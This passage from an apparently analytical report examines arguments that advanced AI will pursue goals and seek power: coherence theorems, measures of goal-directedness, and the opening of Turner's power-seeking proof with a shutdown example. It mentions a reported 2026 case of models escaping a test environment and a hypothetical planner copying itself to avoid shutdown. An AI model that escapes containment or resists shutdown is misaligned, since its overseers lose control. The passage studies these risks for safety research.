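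Bales also rejects the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. The argument for that premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making systems capable, keeping the capable ones and discarding the rest. However, an agent vulnerable to a money pump loses nothing unless someone operates the pump. According to AI Impacts, an agent would correct its own preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to be worth attention, the prospect of losing motivates it to become coherent, and it can change what it prefers. An inconsistency that never comes up in practice could survive a great deal of training.

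Whether all four axioms hold may not matter much for the risk argument. An agent that strictly follows Thornley's policy, or one that will pay any number of pennies to avert a disaster, could still pursue goals very effectively. Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an advanced system is likely to have will sometimes be more useful than finding the right formal model of its decisions.

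### Having preferences in the first place

Shah argues that even if the theorems showed that every highly capable system must maximize expected utility, they would not show that such a system pursues goals. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes how an agent that already has preferences over outcomes should choose under uncertainty. It gives no reason to think that a given machine has such preferences. Shah's examples include the twitching robot and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Nobody can exploit either of them in any clear sense, because it is hard to say what would be a loss for them.

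The mathematics doesn't rule out machines like these, even if the argument is limited to intelligent ones. Shah sees no contradiction in a machine that predicts the world extremely well but doesn't use its predictions when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build it, but anyone who relies on that is using a fact about what people build, which goes beyond the mathematics.

He also argues that the theorem contributes little by considering a world without chance, where advanced AI could predict everything perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But there are no gambles to compare in that world, so most of the axioms don't apply. Only transitivity remains, which means that if the system chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it chooses X over Z. It would be surprising if anyone could derive an AI takeover from transitivity alone.

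Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He expects a system with an explicitly programmed utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. But he concludes that the case for risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals, because coherence doesn't imply it. In this report's terms, a system can be an agent on the input–output reading and satisfy every coherence requirement without being an agent on the goal-pursuit reading.

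Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, accepts this argument but doubts that Yudkowsky ever claimed otherwise. She reads him as saying that *if* we assume an agent is goal-directed, coherence arguments show that expected utility maximization is the correct mathematical model for it. At least one passage in Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions supports her reading. He says there that pure logic can't prove that all apples have the same utility, because someone may prefer some apples to others. His argument applies only after the agent has stated its preferences.

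Shah replied that it doesn't really matter whether the stronger claim is in the texts, because readers end up believing it. Kosoy's reading also makes the arguments less useful for predicting risk, since it assumes goal-directedness, which is the premise in dispute. She concedes that knowing goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints, and she takes this as a reason to look for better mathematics.

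Her own argument for expecting instrumental drives is based on general intelligence. When Shah offered Google Maps as a system that plans without seeking resources, she answered that it works inside a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system, she argued, builds its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would include the fact that resources are useful. She may well be right about the model, but whether the system then acts to get resources depends on how it uses that model, which coherence doesn't determine.

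### Coherence as a force

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people read too much into Shah's objection. She agrees that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour. But predictions about AI are probabilistic, and a consideration can make some behaviours much more likely without ruling out others.

She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers and believes, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they don't go anywhere. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

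She gives a similar example in which an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership provided. Some strange utility function ranks this sequence of purchases highest. But if the assistant just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. Systems that waste less may also outcompete those that waste more.

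Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, because a system that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it makes less progress than one that consistently does either. She also expects the changes to be modest. For example, a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades.

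Thornley's argument raises a doubt about that example. If the creature buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sells it for ten, it loses five blue balls. A fixed price of twelve would prevent this. But the creature could also prevent the loss without completing its preferences, by keeping its vague price and refusing any sale that would leave it worse off than before it bought the ball. So pressure to avoid waste may produce policies like this one as well as consistent prices, though a fixed price is probably easier to follow.

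Grace doesn't know how strong the force is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. People still violate expected utility theory when choosing between the gambles in the Allais paradox. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. The fruit trader lost three cents through three exchanges that it considered improvements, so it could decide that losing three cents was good.

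Shah and Grace ended up with similar views. In the discussion of her essay, Grace distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly. Shah agreed that coherence might push a system from weak goals to strong ones, but took no position on how strongly. He had disputed the inference from intelligence to having any goals at all. Grace agreed that this pressure probably doesn't act on something with no goals. AI Impacts likewise restricts the conclusion to entities with something like preferences.

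*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes applying this pressure deliberately, through penalties for incoherence that developers could use to evaluate or train language models. Each penalty is zero whenever some objective would make sense of the model's behaviour. Because coherence does not restrict which objective that is, the paper presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals. A model that incurs no penalty could have any of a vast range of objectives, including ones that give it no use for power.

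### Whether real behaviour can be incoherent

Grace's argument requires a difference between a system's real preferences and the ones an observer could read into it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that anyone can yet say what that difference is. He set out the underlying problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at one moment, between hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what we will see agents do over time when they are uncertain about the world. To connect the two, we need a definition of coherence for observed behaviour. Ngo considers someone who pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This is a money pump that costs $150 a round if the traveller cares only about location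 and money, but a traveller who cares about whole histories may enjoy the round trip.

Neither preferences over histories nor preferences over states give Ngo the definition he needs. Any sequence of actions fits some set of preferences over histories, while preferences over states leave out reasonable goals, such as an author's wish that at least one person read her book every year for the next thousand years.

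Restricting preferences to states still doesn't give a clear test. An agent that is indifferent between all states is coherent whatever it does. Any behaviour also counts as coherent if the states are described in enough detail, since the traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey, and so is in a new state. When information is incomplete, an agent with strange enough beliefs can do almost anything and still be coherent. For example, a robot that drives into a wall may want to reach the other side and be certain that the wall will open.

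Ngo concludes that formal coherence is not very useful for predicting what real systems will do. He prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still agreed with the essay's general argument.

One reply tries to repair the definition by grouping histories together. Two histories count as the same outcome if no designer, training process or evolutionary process in our part of the universe would favour one over the other. None of these is likely to favour one random pattern of robot twitches over another, so no utility function over these coarser outcomes can single out one pattern, and coherence then rules some behaviour out. Ngo answered that the argument now depends on facts about which goals designers and training processes tend to produce. Someone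 who has those facts can argue from them directly, so coherence adds little.

A reviewer of Shah's essay was more optimistic about the same move. The reviewer argued that any real system has limited resources, and that coherence theorems yield testable predictions once we specify those resources and the outcomes. The reviewer's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to search for food without wasting energy. Shah agreed that the theorems are informative about a particular system like this. He was criticizing the abstract argument, which assumes only that a system is intelligent.

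Ngo's reply to Grace compares utility to the "health points" of a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Health points have some connection to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, responded that a proof that doctors should allocate care by something like health points would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined damage precisely. Ngo granted that such a measure could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but objected to using it to understand or design the organ. By the same reasoning, utility may be good enough for roughly forecasting what a competent system will do, but much less useful for finding out whether a particular network has goals and what they are.

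### The exchange in 2026

Debate under Shah's essay resumed in 2026, when a commenter said that the essay misses how the coherence argument works in practice. Most ways of training an AI system by trial and error grade later outcomes, and a strategy that goes round in circles gets a low grade. Evolution similarly penalizes organisms that waste effort, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Training would remove a love of circular trades for their own sake, even though someone can always describe a creature that has it. The commenter cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that OpenAI models carried out the break-in after escaping a test environment. The commenter argued that models with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

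The reply divides the argument into two parts. The first has to explain why outcomes matter to the system. The second shows that a competent enough system to which outcomes matter will tend to seek things like survival and resources. On this account, Shah's point is only that the first part is necessary, because a system could be perfectly competent at satisfying desires that have nothing to do with outcomes, such as a desire to act at random and never plan.

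The reply concedes a lot. It calls the argument from training "totally valid" as a way to supply the missing part, and says companies already train systems like this. Its author strongly expects by default that powerful future systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but doesn't think anyone has proved this. The original comment makes no explicit concession to Shah, though its author asks whether they have missed something. The comment's case rests on how developers train AI systems, which is the kind of further premise Shah said the argument needed.

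The argument relies heavily on that premise, whose limits differ from those of a theorem. Training removes a preference for circular trades if the trades lower the system's score. It doesn't select against a preference that doesn't lower the score, such as always taking the left-hand of two equally good routes. If a developer also grades how the system reaches a result, for instance by penalizing it for getting round a restriction, training could favour some preferences about actions.

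The reply also suggests that the commenter's past writings tended to assume, without argument, that outcomes matter to the system. A similar dispute about Yudkowsky arose in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 2*, an essay on why AI alignment is technically hard, where a critic objected that he had never said he expects all of a superintelligence's preferences to be about future outcomes. The question matters for design because, if a powerful system can also have strong preferences about how it acts, developers might be able to build one that pursues useful results and still lets people correct it or switch it off.

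## What it takes to pursue a goal

Coherence does not tell us whether a system has goals, so anyone who predicts that advanced AI will pursue goals needs some other account of what that involves. Some researchers look for a goal inside the system. Others hold that a system has a goal if we predict it well by supposing that it has one. Others again test whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. These approaches often agree, but they come apart on some of the following cases:

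- A *thermostat* switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature, and off when it is warmer.
- A *route finder* computes the quickest route across a stored map and displays it.
- A *chess engine* tries out sequences of moves in a model of the game and plays the move that leads to the best positions.
- A *mouse* looks for cheese.
- A *giant lookup table* copies a planner. Someone has run a planning program on every possible percept sequence up to some length and stored the action it chose each time. Up to that length the table has the same agent function as the planner, but all it does is find the right row.

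Nobody could build such a table for an interesting task, as the size of Russell and Norvig's chess table shows. The idea is still useful because it separates what a system does from how it does it.

### Goals, models and plans inside the system

A definition of goal pursuit based on a system's internals could require a stored goal, a model of the world, a search for actions that lead to the goal, or all three. The textbook's goal-based taxi has all three. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, mention proposals that look for a "goal-slot", a part of the system that holds the goal the rest of the system works to achieve. Richard Ngo's longer list includes self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility.

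The chess engine and the route finder each have a goal, a model and a search procedure, but the route finder displays its answer and stops. If the driver ignores the directions, the program does nothing to change the driver's mind. It plans without steering anything, so a search over plans is not enough for goal pursuit in the sense that matters to the risk argument. The thermostat, by contrast, steers a room's temperature all day without a model or search, and its only represented goal is the set temperature.

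The lookup table doesn't search and has no goal-slot. To make it pursue a different outcome, someone would have to run the planner again with a new goal and replace the rows. A recent theorem makes it less clear whether the table has a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that receive a goal as part of their input, as a taxi receives a destination. Suppose such an agent never falls far short of the best possible performance on a large and varied set of simple goals, some of which take several steps. Then anyone who can see its policy can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment by comparing the actions it takes for different goals. For instance, if a taxi in a hurry takes the bridge to the station and the tunnel to the airport, its choices carry information about both roads. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability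 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents, using goals made of only two subgoals.

The proof works from the agent's policy, so it should also apply to a lookup table that copies a sufficiently general planner. The table's rows would hold all the information needed to simulate the environment, but nothing in the table would use it to make predictions. An agent can therefore contain a world model without using it to choose actions. The theorem also assumes an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given, so it doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own.

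Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite an experiment in which mouse brains encoded the animal's progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They also point out that different systems could implement the same goal in very different ways, so a goal detector that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese even though nothing inside it represents cheese.

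An agent's internal workings may not matter to the risk argument, which is the main difficulty with using them to decide whether it pursues a goal. If a planner would copy itself to another computer to stop people from switching it off, a lookup table that reproduces the planner's behavior would take the same steps and do the same harm. The internal workings do matter for predicting behavior in untested situations. When a percept sequence is longer than any in the table, the planner keeps planning, but the table has no row for it.

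### Dennett's intentional stance

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when we can predict it well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will do whatever is rational given them. He calls this way of predicting a system the *intentional stance*. He contrasts it with the *physical stance*, in which we predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

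*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several examples of when it is useful to describe a system as wanting something. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same things. The clearest case for the intentional stance is the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

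The same is true of the chess engine. An opponent could predict its next move by working through its code by hand, but would do much better to look for a strong move. The lookup table gets the same verdict as the planner it copies because the two behave identically. For the route finder, the verdict depends on which goal we attribute to it. "It wants to find the quickest route" predicts its output very well, while "it wants the driver to arrive on time" wrongly leads us to expect it to object when the driver heads for the beach.

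Requiring useful predictions also excludes the empty goals that fit any behaviour. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that models the whole world and then picks the actions that score highest on a utility function built to fit the twitches. That program would be longer than one that just lists the twitches, and no more accurate.

But how useful a prediction is depends on who is predicting. Shah has pointed out that many people without technical training have no better way to predict their laptops than to treat them as wanting things. They still have no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. The intentional stance is their best method only because they know so little. Requiring the predictions to be accurate as well, including in new situations, would rule out the laptop. But the risk argument concerns situations nobody has observed, such as one in which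 an AI system could take control away from people for good, and a goal that has predicted a system's behaviour so far may stop predicting it there. We need a further reason to expect the goal to keep predicting the behaviour, which might come from how the system works internally or how developers trained it.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, which is one sign that it isn't trying to block it. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit, by contrast, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

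Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts heading left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the wrong side.

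To separate ends from means, a further experiment makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, and then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic series of such experiments identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents learn about every change and always respond optimally. A real mouse that wanted cheese but learned badly could fail the test, so these experiments also face the problem of telling goals from competence.

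The thermostat alone fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

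The route finder passes the test for only some changes. When a road closes and a different route becomes fastest, the program finds it once its map includes the closure. But if drivers began turning left whenever the screen showed a right turn, the program would never detect the change. If the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player wins, the chess engine would keep trying to checkmate its opponent until someone edited the rules in its code. The same search procedure would then find quite different moves. Whether the engine passes depends on whether that edit informs the engine or redesigns it, which is hard to say.

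The lookup table can adapt as the planner does, even though its rows are fixed, because the planner's agent function is fixed too. That function specifies what the planner does after every percept sequence, including sequences in which it discovers that its buttons now do something else, and the table contains the same responses. If the mouse in the example were a table of this kind, with rows long enough to cover hundreds of trials, it would switch from right to left exactly when the planner did. The table and the planner would behave differently only if someone changed the planner's model directly, without going through its senses. The same reasoning applies to a neural network whose weights no longer change but which can respond to evidence in its input.

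The causal test can also reveal influence that a design seems to rule out. Recommender systems that learn from clicks may push people towards more extreme opinions, because extreme opinions are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the real user. Kenton and colleagues object that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model and, in turn, the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

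### Weighing "agent" against "device"

Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that optimizes a utility function, perhaps with some mistakes. Before seeing any behaviour, they give each kind a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

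P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability that an agent would have produced the observed actions, given what the system observed. It is a weighted average over all candidate agents. M_d is the corresponding average over candidate devices.

The experiment used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its last move (four possibilities). This gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible deterministic devices. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and usually takes a step along a shortest path to it. The scores below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better fit.

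| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
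| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The straight path to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy path to the blue one by about 98,000 to 1. The odds are higher for the clumsy triangle because it made more moves, most of them hard to explain without the balloon, not because it is more of an agent.

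The random run gets a 92% probability of being a device, but this shows only that "device" did better than "agent". The calculation has to divide all the probability between the two hypotheses, even when neither predicts the moves well. Here both did worse than guessing each move with equal probability, which would score 138.6.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend heavily on which candidates are considered. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. If agents can have only a single fixed goal, the agent score is 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the triangle is clearly classified as a device.

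A more general version would consider every possible program and give shorter ones more weight. This creates a difficulty, because a device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the system runs. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, and say that the weights could reflect the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

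Kenton and colleagues have two other objections. A system that makes only one yes-or-no choice has so few possible behaviours that no goal could describe them more briefly. The method also uses only what the system actually did, so it could wrongly classify something like the pipe-blocking rock as an agent.

### How much better than chance a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's actions by supposing that it optimizes a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

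To make predictions from a utility function, we need to know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the policy that achieves that expected utility while being as random as possible in every other way, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

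exp(β × EU(a))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of a. The number β describes competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose badly.

MEG is then the average improvement over guessing, at whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the improvements.

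A mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is about 0.69, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Assigning each move a probability of 0.5 gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as closely on where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign.

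Often nobody knows what the utility function might be. In that case we choose some variables, consider every utility function of those variables, and take the highest score. Depending on the variables we choose, this could reintroduce the trivial result about utility maximization. Suppose a third mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, a utility function can effectively only favour cheese, favour no cheese or be indifferent. None of these three predicts the mouse's moves better than chance, so the mouse scores 0. If utility can also depend on the action, a function that assigns 1 to going left predicts every move, and the mouse scores 0.69. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score in this way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness with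 respect to variables that exclude the system's actions. For the same reason, they say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

As with the two-state machine, leaving the actions out helps only if the remaining variables don't record them. If we let utility depend on the mouse's final position, the mouse that always goes left gets 0.69 again, and we can't tell whether it likes the left square or can only turn one way.

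### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of four rows and ten columns with a cliff along the top. An agent earns 10 points in a goal square, loses 10 at the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. Wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the cliff. The researchers computed MEG for the environment's reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

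One experiment made a good policy worse by adding random moves. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were close to zero. The first policy makes the best move nine times out of ten, but it probably scored only 2.4 because, under the model, a competent system makes fewer mistakes where they do more harm, and this policy is as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else.

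In the other experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal became easier to reach as the number of goal squares increased. The score for the environment's reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. When many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at the goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described them well. With one goal square, this score was 34.3, which is lower than the score for the environment's reward even though the search was meant to cover every utility function. The search can get stuck before it finds the best one, so it only guarantees a lower bound.

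MEG measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, and more decisions provide more evidence. A thermostat that makes 1,000 on-or-off decisions could score up to 693 for keeping the room at the right temperature, a thousand times the maximum for the mouse with one choice. So we can't rank systems in different environments by their scores, and a high score doesn't mean a system is dangerous.

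A high score doesn't show that a goal is final, either. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the distant one. For example, a system that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, because we don't have to look far into the future, but it also means that the measure can't always distinguish a system's final goals from its instrumental ones.

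MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness, rather than giving a yes or no like the test in *Discovering Agents*, and researchers can compute it for small environments. But it describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by measuring MEG again after changing how the environment works.

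### Comparing with random goals

Xu and Rivera don't ask which goal a policy serves. They compare how often the policy would turn up if someone picked a goal at random and optimized for it with how often it would turn up if someone picked a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random goal) / P(π | picked at random)

For example, the two-state machine has four policies, so each has a probability of 1/4 if we pick one at random. If we instead give A and B random values and pick the best policy, half the time A is worth more and the best policy is to go to A and stay there. That policy has G = 0.5/0.25 = 2, and so does the policy of going to B and staying there. "Always stay" and "always switch" are never uniquely best, so they have G = 0.

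For larger problems, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state permanently, which policies optimized for a goal did less often. They also tried to identify policies optimized for *sparse* goals, where only a few states matter, as a stand-in for simple goals, but their classifiers could not reliably distinguish these from policies optimized for goals that value every state. A similar classifier could determine from a small language model's internal activity whether training had graded all the words in each text or only a few. But grading fewer words doesn't obviously give a model goals, so the classifier may be detecting only the training method.

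One of Xu and Rivera's tests resembles the lookup-table case. In a simulated taxi game, they compared policies that chose moves directly from a table of learned values with policies that used the same tables to guide a search. The classifiers gave both kinds roughly similar ratings. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive, but a measure based only on the policy can't rate a system higher for searching unless the search changes what the system does.

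### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Each of these methods requires someone to first choose candidate goals, variables or a class of devices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. To decide whether a system is an agent, they say, we have to settle where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its output count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°. They describe these choices as arbitrary and call the set a *reference frame*. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

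The people who proposed the measures accept much of this. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position shows up as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable.

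Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good, so a determined search looks the same as wandering. MEG is zero here, since the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. They argue that zero is also the highest score possible in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is correct, but it is a limit on the evidence this grid can provide, and observing the mouse in a grid with cheese would provide more.

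The point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does a mouse that comes for a piece of cheese want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow? We can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for a yellow block, but we can never test them all. Adding a second mouse that wants the same cheese makes each mouse's best move depend on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

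Rajcic and Søgaard also offer experimental evidence against looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and from this they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, the classifiers may have been the wrong kind, and a method that fails on raw weights may succeed on a network's internal activity, which Xu and Rivera used.

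The general objection is weaker than it seems. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a train has only one speed in any given frame. Similarly, people who agree on the variables and the candidate goals will get the same MEG for the same policy. The risk argument also helps us choose the frame. If the worry is that a system will stop people from switching it off, the natural test is whether it keeps finding ways to stay on when we change which actions would achieve that. We can run this test without determining the system's final goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, though they would prefer to observe how systems act in realistic simulations.

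The objection does apply to goals that nobody thought to test for. A test for cheese-seeking won't reveal that the mouse is after the warm spot next to the cheese, unless the two are sometimes in different places. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because the goals people most need to find are the ones the developers didn't intend. Low scores on every candidate goal should therefore reassure people much less than a high score on one of them should worry them.

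### The five cases compared

Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and a mouse, Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat, and MacDermott and colleagues discuss a mouse. The other verdicts below follow from applying each definition to a case that its paper does not discuss.

| Account | Thermostat | Lookup table | Route finder | Chess engine | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represented goal | Only a set temperature | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
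| World model | No | In its rows, if the planner was general enough | Yes, a map | Yes, the rules | Probably |
| Search over plans | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Intentional stance | Borderline | Same as the planner | Yes, for finding quick routes | Yes, for winning | Yes |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | No, unless we include its designers | Yes, if the change shows up in its percepts | Yes, if the change reaches its map | Only after someone edits its rules | Yes, if it can learn of the change |
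| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Same as the planner | Probably agent | Agent | Agent, if it heads for the cheese often enough |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | High for room temperature | Same as the planner | High for travel time | Probably high for winning, but too hard to compute | From 0 to 0.69 for cheese, with one choice |

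## Which utility functions make power useful

Even a system that clearly pursues a goal has reason to seek power only if power helps with that goal. The risk argument's third premise is that survival, resources and power help with most goals, and several researchers have tried to prove something like it. Most of their proofs take a large set of possible goals and count how many favour keeping options open. The result depends heavily on which goals are in the set. If the set contains every utility function over histories, the kind that fits every program, then as many goals can favour closing options off as keeping them open.

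### One way to shut down, three ways to carry on

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which uses a standard model of an agent in an environment called a *Markov decision process*. The environment is always in one of finitely many states. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total. Because the rewards depend only on states, this total is a kind of state-based utility.

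Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

Suppose a robot has two buttons. The first switches it off for good. The second takes it to a hallway, from which it must go to the kitchen, the garden or the garage and stay there. Off is also a state, and the robot keeps collecting its reward after switching off. We draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is very close to 1, the best choice depends almost entirely on the reward of the final state. There are four final states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best with probability 1/4 and pressing the second button is best with probability 3/4.

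In this calculation, the robot has no particular dislike of being off, and its chance of ending up in the garden is also 1/4. But the first button commits it to a single final state, while the second leaves three open.

The robot also has to be patient. Switching off beats going to the hallway when

R(Off) > (1 − γ) × R(hallway) + γ × M

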